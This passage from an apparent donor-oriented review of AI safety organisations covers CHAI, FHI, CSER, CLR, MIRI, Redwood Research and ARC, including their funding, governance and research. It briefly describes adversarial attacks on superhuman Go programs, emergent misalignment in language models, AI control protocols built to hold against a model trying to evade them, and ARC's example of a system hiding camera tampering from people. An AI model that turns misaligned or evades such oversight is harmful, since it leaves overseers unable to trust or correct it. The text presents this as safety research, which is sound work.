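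CHAI's best-known experiment came in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described the winning method as a silly strategy that no human would fall for. He took the result as a warning about deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in general, because nobody could explain how the programs worked or predict where they would fail. The result does show that a system can perform far above human level in ordinary play and still have a serious flaw that its designers have missed, but one weakness in Go programs can't establish a conclusion about deep learning in general.

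### The dispute over academic centres

The main argument for academic centres is that they can reach researchers who would ignore an outside institute. CHAI sent most of its papers to selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. Russell wanted its approach to become normal in computer science rather than stay within what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Founders Pledge counted three CHAI papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, among the best-received AI safety papers in the wider field. Their acceptance is good evidence of quality, but a reviewer can accept a clever paper on learning human preferences without worrying about losing control of AI.

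Russell also reached an audience far beyond computer science when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. CHAI put that audience in the tens of millions. The BBC probably would not have invited the head of a small independent institute to give the lectures.

Academics choose their own subjects, which is a drawback for a donor who cares mainly about catastrophes. CHAI's publications include a paper on diagnosing hepatitis B and several on recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. Another paper, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced a multiple-choice test of language models' knowledge. Companies have since used this test widely to show how capable their new models are. Measuring capability is useful, but it isn't research on controlling the models.

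Russell answers that the control problem already exists. A recommender system that pursues a fixed goal, such as keeping people engaged, can harm its users while doing exactly what its designers asked. On this view, studying today's systems helps researchers learn about more dangerous ones. The argument is reasonable for recommender systems, but it doesn't address hepatitis.

Even CHAI's work on severe risk may have taken the wrong approach. Thomas and Eli doubted that assistance games would help with systems built by deep learning. The theory describes a machine that tries to maximise the human's reward, but they thought the hard part was getting a trained network to try to do that at all. Thomas put the chance that deep learning would lead to human-level AI at about 95%, and Eli at over 80%. Russell wrote in 2022 that CHAI was only in the first phase of turning its model into a practical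 framework.

Deep learning has advanced a great deal since then, which supports their forecast. But Russell's main objection is to its safety. In February 2026, he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that no amount of "papering over" would fix it, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). If he is right, companies will need a different way of building AI, and CHAI's theory could become very useful. The theory will matter much less if deep learning can be made safe or if companies carry on with it regardless. CHAI's students also work on many other things, including how language models learn from human feedback, so the value of a donation to CHAI doesn't depend only on assistance games.

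### CHAI and its alumni since 2021

CHAI kept growing after the pandemic. In the year to April 2023 it added three postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliates, and its student researchers published 32 papers. In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, a weekend in Berkeley at which 51 people planned research on provably safe AI with funding from the National Science Foundation. The workshop did little to reduce CHAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy, though government money on the scale that Russell had applied for in 2016 would have reduced it a lot.

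The careers of its former students are probably the best argument for having funded CHAI. Russell and his earlier report name the next employers of ten people who finished there between mid-2020 and spring 2023. Six went to universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Two joined DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, who worked on its technical safety team. One went to Cruise, a self-driving car company, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, a new AI safety research organisation he had helped found.

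Some of them soon had their own research groups. In 2022 Thomas and Eli's list of technical AI safety groups included FAR.AI and the MIT laboratory of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on assistance games as a student at CHAI. Only part of this is due to CHAI, because strong students at Berkeley would have found good jobs anyway, but without CHAI some of them would probably have worked on something else.

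According to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), CHAI invited about 250 people to a four-day meeting in California in June 2026, compared with just over 150 who had attended online in 2021. The programme had also broadened to include language model safety and AI governance alongside assistance games. CHAI doesn't seem to have published a budget since its 2022 plan, so it is unclear whether its spending also grew. Its five-year grant from Open Philanthropy was due to end around January 2026, unless CHAI had permission to spend the money later.

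## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studied AI alongside other dangers to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Both were academic centres, like CHAI at Berkeley. By 2021 FHI had received much larger grants than CSER, but a hiring freeze kept it from spending a large part of its biggest one. Oxford closed FHI in 2024, while CSER is still open.

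### FHI's growth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with three years of funding. He wanted people from several disciplines to work on large questions about humanity's future, away from the usual academic pressures. The institute's first money was a small part of the more than £70m that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford that year.

In its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He says that 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had created, about 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, and about 20% from private donors. The total was a little over £4m, and some of it was for work that had little to do with FHI's main interests. Amlin, for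 instance, wanted to find out whether insurers' use of the same imperfect catastrophe models put the whole industry at risk.

AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident, when the AI chapter of a book on existential risks that Bostrom began in 2009 grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The book warned that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and became a bestseller. By then FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, and it soon received much more money. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8m in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, and the European Research Council gave €2m for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

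Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The second grant was about three times the total from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors up to 2016. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI had received over $20m from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from SFF. It therefore depended on one donor about as heavily as CHAI did.

FHI used the money to set up an AI governance team, a biosafety team and a two-year programme for young researchers. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

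### FHI's technical work in 2021

FHI's researchers were still producing good technical work in 2021. That year, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Michael Cohen and colleagues designed a program that learns to copy a human teacher and asks the teacher what to do when it is unsure. The program keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability.

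Suppose one model predicts that the teacher will turn left with probability 70% and right with probability 30%, while another gives each direction 50%. The program turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks for help the remaining 20%. As the program rules out bad models, the remaining models' predictions become more similar, so it asks for help less often.

If one of the models is correct, the program never takes an action more often than the teacher would, because the lowest probability in the set can't be higher than the correct one. Cohen and colleagues used this to show that the program's risk of causing a catastrophe is at most proportional to the teacher's. The weak point is the assumption that the set contains a correct model of the teacher, which would be hard to check for a real person.

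Another group, which included FHI's Owain Evans, wrote *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test whose questions touch on common misconceptions. More advanced language models tended to do worse on it because they had learned to imitate what people write, including people's mistakes. DeepMind researchers co-wrote the first paper and OpenAI researchers the second, so FHI was working closely with both companies when it could hardly hire anyone itself.

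### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that the hiring freeze began in late 2020 and that the faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions.

The fundraising ban is also why FHI gave donors no financial figures in 2021, since sharing them would presumably have counted as asking for money. FHI did say it had enough to last until it could raise funds again, which it expected to do in early 2022. Donors could see there was a problem but couldn't tell how much money FHI had or what it would do with more.

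The freeze was especially damaging because FHI hired people for only two or three years at a time. These short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of hires. If a third to a half of contracts end each year and 30% of those are renewed, an institute that can't hire loses between 23% and 35% of its staff a year. Starting from 40 people, it would have between 17 and 24 after two years. FHI's actual headcount also depended on the exceptions and on a whole team leaving in 2021, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 level.

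A large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and the freezes that followed. Staff also once counted 308 emails about getting one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Sometimes the university couldn't accept a donor's money. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and a donor offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world. The project needed outside software engineers, but accepting a grant to hire them proved too difficult for Oxford, so the expansion never happened.

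### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent institute affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Allan Dafoe had started the program in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.

The team left mainly to gain control over its own operations. Sandberg says it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration. The move also allowed Dafoe to take a job at DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel became acting director.

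GovAI had about $3.5m in cash at the end of 2021 and was not actively asking for donations. It expected the money to last two to three years, or less if it grew faster, which implies spending of roughly $1.2m to $1.75m a year. Within months of leaving FHI, the team had enough money and could make its own hiring decisions, while FHI could not fundraise and could do little hiring.

GovAI was probably easier to move than most academic groups. Its researchers needed no laboratory to write about subjects such as China's influence on technical standards and the failed 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and they could keep working with academics from outside the university. A group that relied on doctoral students would have lost more by leaving.

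### Why Oxford closed FHI

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. Sandberg calls its last years "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He also admits that FHI shared some of the blame because it put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how its messages would come across, and kept working informally after it had grown too large to do so.

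Oxford has said very little about closing FHI, and neither of the two statements quoted here gives a reason. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, a university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution. The university told The Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

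Bostrom told Ough that the university's explanation was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. This partly matches FHI's own account, since Sandberg also says that the faculty had too few administrators to handle FHI's hiring. The disagreement is over whether the faculty could have fixed this if it had wanted to. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. That may be true, but the faculty's chair declined to comment, so most of the evidence about the faculty's motives comes from people it had frustrated.

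The faculty had complaints of its own. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card they had forgotten to cancel. These were small things, but they annoyed the people whose help FHI needed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator before helping set up CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". His criticism deserves more weight than most because he had run such an institute at both universities.

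According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, philosophers at Oxford valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. By the end, FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, which made it an odd institute for a philosophy faculty to run, however well the two had got on.

FHI also had problems with its own management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

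In January 2023, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. By Bostrom's account, the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. It can't have caused the freeze, which had started more than two years earlier. But during the suspension Bostrom could not work for FHI or even contact his colleagues, who said the university would discuss the institute's future only with him as director, so FHI lost about seven months when it badly needed to negotiate.

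Senior staff considered several options, including joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department and leaving the university. They suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, and they valued their connection with Oxford too much to leave. Bostrom later wished that he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

The Global Priorities Institute, which studies how to do the most good, dealt with the same faculty, and its experience suggests that FHI's troubles were partly specific to FHI. It hired two philosophers in 2021, during FHI's freeze, and outlasted FHI. Its research was much closer to ordinary philosophy and economics and suited the faculty better, but it still spent only about £1m in the 2020–21 academic year, against a planned £1.4m.

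### CSER's money and work

CSER was smaller than FHI and began more slowly. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of SFF, founded it in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director, and its first postdocs started in September 2015.

CSER spent $854,000 in 2020 and $1.3m in 2021, and planned to spend $1.3m again in 2022. Its 2021 spending was about the same as CHAI's. The money came from research grants and private gifts. One grant funded a project, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, that covered biological and environmental risks as well as AI. SFF, a private donor whose largest funder had helped to found CSER, had given it only a little over $200,000 by June 2022.

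CSER's grants were due to start running out in early 2022, and all of them would end by mid-2024. It had given the same dates a year earlier, so it had apparently won no grant in 2021 that ran past mid-2024. At the end of 2021, it could promise a new researcher at most about two and a half years of funding. CSER could have used more money if a donor committed it for several years.

Some of CSER's work in 2021 was clearly about AI safety. OpenAI had promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examined whether promises of this kind would be legal in Europe. It found that OpenAI's might break EU rules against agreements that restrict competition, especially if the companies involved were market leaders and close to building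 human-level AI. This was useful to learn early, because a promise meant to prevent a dangerous race does much less good if a court can strike it down when the race is nearly over.

In another paper, Jess Whittlestone of CSER and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build their own ability to monitor AI. Their examples came from existing systems, but a government that can measure those will be better prepared for more powerful ones later.

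### The dispute over CSER's breadth

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, who wrote short evaluations of organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future, suggested that many of CSER's researchers were not really focused on it. At least one other reviewer had the same impression that year. This criticism of the researchers' priorities is slightly different from a complaint that CSER studied too many subjects, because a researcher can study volcanoes out of concern that an enormous eruption might end civilisation, or study AI while thinking only about the next few years.

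For a donor who cares about AI safety, though, both problems mean that part of a general gift pays for something else. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. If it had divided its 2021 spending equally among them, AI would have received about $325,000. The true amount could easily have been half or twice that.

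Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) contains evidence that could be used to defend this breadth. In 2022 CSER's researchers published 24 papers and other works, some in leading journals such as *Nature*. The best-known dealt with extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. CSER also advised the British government, the European Union and the office of the UN Secretary-General on pandemics and the nuclear risks of the war in Ukraine, as well as AI. The Future of Life Institute donated to CSER and so had good reason to describe it favourably, but the papers are public and anyone can judge them.

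Officials who have found a centre useful on pandemics may listen when it raises AI, which few governments took seriously in 2021. Breadth can also help researchers notice new problems. FHI came to AI safety through a general book on existential risk, and a donor who had insisted in 2009 on a single established subject would probably have funded something else. This is a good argument for having a few broad centres, but a weaker one for giving to CSER for AI safety in particular, because the subject already had specialists by 2021. Restricting a grant to AI would have dealt with most of the problem, if CSER's researchers wanted to do the work.

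### CSER since 2021

Whittlestone left CSER for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience around the end of 2021, but CSER could still recruit. It hired Jessica Bland and Paul Ingram in 2021 and Matthew Connelly as director in 2023. CSER said it could not have recruited Connelly without the Future of Life Institute's funding for the five-year post.

Connelly left the job before the five years were up. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* lists Amadae as director in 2026. It is unclear why Connelly left or whether the rest of the money went to his successor.

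In 2023 Cambridge put CSER and two centres that study AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which still lists CSER as one of its three research centres in 2026. All the grants CSER had in 2021 were due to end by mid-2024, so it must have found new money or got permission to spend the old grants later, but its current budget is unclear. CSER has reported 14 full-time staff, about a third as many as FHI had at its peak.

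Cambridge has also helped CSER raise money through a page on the university's fundraising site, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, which invites donors to support the centre. Oxford had similarly helped FHI in 2005, when Bostrom made his case to the university's development office for a share of Martin's gift, but in 2020 it would not let FHI ask for money.

### What a host university gives and takes away

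Researchers accept a university's rules in return for its name, its students and its academic posts. The name helps with officials and journalists, and FHI's staff were reluctant to give it up even when the institute was close to collapse. FHI's scholarships supported Oxford doctoral students in law, engineering, medicine and zoology, whom a small charity would have struggled to find. A university can also offer an academic career, including a professorship, which an independent institute can't do even if it pays for the same research. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists an assistant professor in global risk among CSER's members.

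In exchange, the university controls appointments. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic career. New staff also had to fit Oxford's pay scales. FHI grew to about 40 people despite these irritating rules. The freeze was much worse because FHI could no longer decide to hire anyone.

In 2021, FHI was held back more by Oxford's limits on hiring than by a lack of money. Its position was roughly that of a hypothetical institute with £3m a year whose university approves posts costing only £1m. Such an institute would immediately do more research if the university approved another post, but not if a donor gave it another £1m. CSER's grants were running out, so it was closer to the ordinary case in which more money means more research.

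A longer runway can make an institute look safer while its work shrinks. An institute with £6m in the bank that plans to spend £2m next year has a runway of three years. If its university then freezes hiring and planned spending falls to £1m, the runway doubles to six years, but the institute has lost half its work and may soon lose the people who would have to rebuild it.

Before giving to an academic centre, a donor should find out who approves its appointments and whether recent ones went through. CSER, CHAI and FHI differed greatly in this respect, so a rule against funding universities would be too crude. Once a dispute has started, though, a donor has few options. FHI had help from a separate charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, but a charity can't approve a post at Oxford. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. According to staff who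 spoke to Ough, Oxford did not welcome this, even though Open Philanthropy had funded the largest grant in the philosophy faculty's history.

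## The Center on Long-Term Risk and other independent institutes

Independent institutes could hire whomever they liked, unlike FHI at Oxford, but they had no university to support them if donations stopped. In late 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London had enough money for about six months. A year later MIRI in Berkeley had enough for five years. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which both started work in 2021, weren't asking the public for donations.

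### How CLR began

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Brian Tomasik, who had published essays on utilitarianism online since 2006, ran a Facebook poll that month to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and CLR's *Transparency* page lists expenses of $28,422 for 2014. It later became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity.

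The institute moved from Berlin to London in late 2019 and renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. CLR (2020) explained that the old name sounded grandiose for such a small group and that British law restricts the word "institute". Its staff also kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with activism or direct charity. The name therefore gives little idea of what makes CLR unusual. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

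### Why CLR puts extreme suffering first

CLR tries to prevent s-risks, which are events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. An s-risk doesn't have to involve extinction, or even a future that is bad overall. CLR's example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures, some wonderful and some horrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness you expect for each unit of suffering and how much you think it takes to make up for that suffering. If you expect 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and think 10 are enough to make up for it, you should want humanity to survive. If you think it takes 1,000, you would do better to work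 on making the future less bad.

CLR thought that many people were too optimistic about the first number. Some well-known effective altruists had put it at a million to one, which CLR attributed partly to wishful thinking. A powerful AI system that didn't care about suffering might create minds that suffer as a by-product of its work, for example by simulating past worlds for research. CLR also argued that there are many such routes to an s-risk, so at least one may well happen even if each is unlikely. The strength of this argument depends on how unlikely each route is. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one happens, but if each has a 0.01% chance, the combined chance is only 0.1%.

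Thomas and Eli were sceptical. Thomas thought most of the worry was about s-risks that an AI system causes on purpose, and he put the chance of one below 1%. Eli put it at about 5%. Thomas put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 70%, making it more than 70 times as likely by his estimates, so s-risks should come first only if they are correspondingly worse or much easier to prevent. Someone who thinks extreme suffering matters more than anything else could easily accept that they are that much worse. Better forecasts wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is partly ethical.

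CLR urged people who shared its ethics to cooperate with those working to prevent extinction rather than fight them, and it chose research that both groups might find useful.

### From suffering to bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk made conflict between AI systems its main subject because it thought threats made in such conflicts might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer, but one in a conflict might. If the system doesn't care about others but its opponent does, it can threaten to cause suffering to get its way, and it may carry out the threat if negotiations fail.

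Jesse Clifton, who was CLR's research director, wrote the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning. One of its ideas is the surrogate goal, where an AI system commits to acting as if it had a different goal whenever someone threatens it. For example, a system that protects people might treat a threat to smash a worthless statue as seriously as a threat to hurt them. A blackmailer could then get just as much by threatening the statue, and if negotiations failed, only the statue would be lost. The difficulty is making the commitment believable, since a blackmailer who doubts it will go back to threatening people.

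A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised AI safety research, agreed that conflict was the most plausible way for an s-risk to happen. But the reviewer thought other technical research would do more good unless s-risks were vastly worse than extinction.

### An experiment with rival ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied one way negotiations can fail even when both sides want to be fair. For example, two companies could separately train AI negotiators that learn different ideas of fairness. In the paper's simplest game, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

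| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian rule, which maximises the total payoff, favours Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An egalitarian rule, which maximises the payoff of the worse-off player, favours Stravinsky, because that player then gets 2 instead of 1. A third rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the payoffs. It favours tossing a coin that both players can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

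Each rule is reasonable and treats the players impartially. But if player 1 is a utilitarian and player 2 an egalitarian, they choose different concerns and both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning systems would run into this problem by training agents with two existing methods. In one, called LOLA, each agent takes into account how its opponent will learn. The other is a version of tit-for-tat in which an agent cooperates according to a given rule of fairness and punishes an opponent that cheats. The agents played four repeated games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the concert game and a modified coin game, have several, and the players prefer different ones.

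Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had trained separately. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse if they shared a rule of fairness and much worse if they didn't. Some of the tit-for-tat agents in the modified coin game punished opponents that followed a different rule of fairness, treating this as cheating.

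The proposed remedy was to give the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one. If its opponent seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only what it still classifies as cheating. Two agents that accept the same two rules and pick at random match half the time, so they should need about two picks on average. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no rule in common.

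However, a stubborn opponent can exploit a flexible agent. If player 1 accepts both rules and player 2 insists on the egalitarian one, they end up at the Stravinsky concert, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Player 2 therefore gains by being stubborn, but if the players insist on different rules, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found no way to avoid this trade-off. They also assumed that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which real negotiators often try to hide.

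These games are very small and involve no threats, so they differ greatly from the conflicts that worry CLR. Still, the results show that training each system to be fair isn't enough. That finding is useful to anyone who expects companies to let AI systems negotiate for them, regardless of that person's views on s-risks. Allan Dafoe of DeepMind co-wrote the paper.

### CLR's budget and its main donor

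The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to spend $1.83m in 2021 and expected to have 13.7 full-time-equivalent staff, or about $134,000 a person. Its planned spending was higher than the roughly $1.3m that CHAI and CSER each actually spent that year. CLR had only $950,000 in reserve in October 2020.

*CLR's Annual Report 2021* puts the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) at about 14 full-time-equivalent staff, whereas Thomas and Eli estimated 5 to 10 in 2022. Their estimate may be lower because they were listing groups that work on technical AI safety, and CLR also had staff for grantmaking, events and operations. CLR's own figure is better for the whole organisation.

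In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new Swiss non-profit, gave CLR about $1.24m, two-thirds of CLR's planned budget for the year. SFF's $1.2m, which CLR had not yet received in early December, made up more than half of CLR's net assets at that time. EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* puts SFF's total funding for CLR up to June 2022 at just over $1.2m, which suggests that SFF had given CLR little else. CLR considered its financial position good but said it might have serious trouble continuing at the same level without CERR.

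CERR aimed to improve the quality of life of future generations, which is close to CLR's concern. Donors who agreed with Thomas and Eli about the odds would probably have given CLR very little. A donor with an unusual ethical view can therefore sustain research on a subject for years when most of the field considers it a low priority, and the research may later interest other people. CLR's staff advised on setting up the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that has since paid for some of CLR's experiments.

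Relying on a sympathetic donor also weakens scrutiny. CLR's staff advised CERR on its grants while CERR paid much of CLR's costs, so neither was well placed to judge the other. Outsiders could hardly judge CLR's work either, because CLR had no systematic review by outside experts and left much of its research unpublished, out of concern that drawing attention to s-risks might be harmful. That concern is reasonable, since research on which threats work could help someone who wants to make them, but a new donor is left with little to go on besides trust.

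### CLR since 2021

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2022) and its later accounts (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) no longer mention CERR, and use the name Polaris Ventures for the Swiss funder that CLR had advised. By 2026 CLR listed Macroscopic Ventures among its funders. CERR, Polaris Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures may well be successive names for one organisation, in which case CLR has had the same main backer throughout. Coefficient Giving is also on the 2026 list, so CLR no longer depends only on donors who share its ethics.

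The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran short of money in 2023, which it blamed on "recent events", probably the collapse of FTX. It cut its original budget for the year by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Planned salaries fell by a third, from £1.07m in its *Budget* for 2022 to £718,000 in its *Budget* for 2023, and planned pension contributions fell from about £80,000 to under £6,000. CLR soon felt able to expand again. The middle estimate in its *Budget* for 2024 was $2.86m, but its *2025 Budget* was smaller, at £1.5m.

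Clifton stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left that August. Tristan Cook now runs CLR, and Niels Warncke leads its experimental research. Much of that research is about "emergent misalignment", in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to act maliciously in general. CLR's researchers helped write the first paper on it. They also led work on a simple countermeasure called inoculation prompting, which is to ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

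This fits CLR's ethics well, though it looks like a big change of subject. The *Alignment Newsletter*'s reviewer had seen little reason to expect an AI system that wanted people to suffer. Through emergent misalignment, training can accidentally produce a malicious character. A rude or cruel chatbot is still very far from astronomical suffering, but this is better evidence than CLR had in 2016.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still works on bargaining and is drafting proposals for AI companies on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how AI systems bargain, such as surrogate goals, that should leave every side at least as well off as before. CLR wanted to raise $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire up to three more experimental researchers.

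### MIRI's money and its failed programme

MIRI spent about $7.5m in 2020 and a similar amount in 2021, more than five times as much as CHAI or CSER and about four times CLR's budget. At the end of 2021 it had around $30m in cash and pledges, about two-thirds of it from the cryptocurrency gifts mentioned earlier, and it planned to spend $6m in 2022.

In 2017 MIRI launched several new research projects and kept nearly all of the details secret. In December 2020 it announced that they had been disappointing and that it was winding them down, and most of its engineers left. Its spending hardly changed the following year. MIRI had the largest budget among the non-profits just after its main programme had failed, so budget size was a poor measure of progress.

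Because MIRI had kept most of the work secret, outsiders couldn't tell that it was going badly until MIRI told them. MIRI deserves some credit for announcing the failure instead of letting the projects fade away. The failure doesn't prove that the money was badly spent, because most attempts at a very hard problem will fail. But other researchers can learn from a failed attempt only if they know what was tried, and MIRI published very little about this one.

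Some of MIRI's public work in 2021 was good and probably cheap, since mathematical theory needs little funding beyond salaries. Scott Garrabrant developed a mathematical theory of time and cause called finite factored sets. Suppose you toss two coins, and let X be whether the first lands heads and Y be whether the two match. X depends only on the first coin, while Y depends on both. The theory treats X as coming before Y because everything that affects X also affects Y, but not the reverse. Garrabrant hoped this would let people work out the order of events without first drawing a diagram of causes.

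MIRI had 11 research staff in 2022, according to Thomas and Eli. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public that calls for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. Some of the money MIRI received for research in 2021 has therefore probably paid for advocacy. By late 2025 it was running its first public fundraiser in six years.

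### Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center

Redwood Research, founded in Berkeley by Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris, began its public research on AI safety in 2021. Its first project was to get a language model to continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt. Violence in fiction was only a convenient test. If Redwood could reliably build this restriction into a model without making its writing much worse, companies might use the same method to prevent something more serious, such as deception. By 2022 Redwood had 12 to 15 research staff.

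The Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley, was smaller and more theoretical. Paul Christiano founded it in April 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and it had three researchers the following year. They worked mainly on how to find out what an AI system knows when people can't check its answers.

Suppose a system guards a diamond and can predict what will happen to it. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the security camera. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the screen doesn't. ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's information. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that uses the system's information and one that predicts what a person would believe give the same answers, so they score equally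 well in training. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when an honest answer matters most.

Thomas thought this was one of the most promising approaches to AI safety, but he wasn't sure that a solution existed even in theory.

Neither Redwood nor ARC was looking for public donations in 2021, and both had more trouble finding good researchers than finding money. Redwood said it didn't expect to produce much more research with more money, and ARC was trying to hire.

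Redwood has since shifted to working mostly on "AI control", which means safeguards that should hold even if a model is actively trying to get around them. For example, a company might use a weaker, trusted model to check code written by a stronger model it doesn't trust.

In 2022 Beth Barnes was leading a project at ARC to test whether language models could gain power for themselves, and in late 2023 the project became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano left ARC in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, while ARC continued its theoretical research.

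## Safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI employed some of the best-known AI safety researchers in 2021. Their teams could use more computing power and more advanced models than almost any university or non-profit. But they depended on managers who also had products to build, and most of OpenAI's safety team had just left.

### How a company pays for safety research

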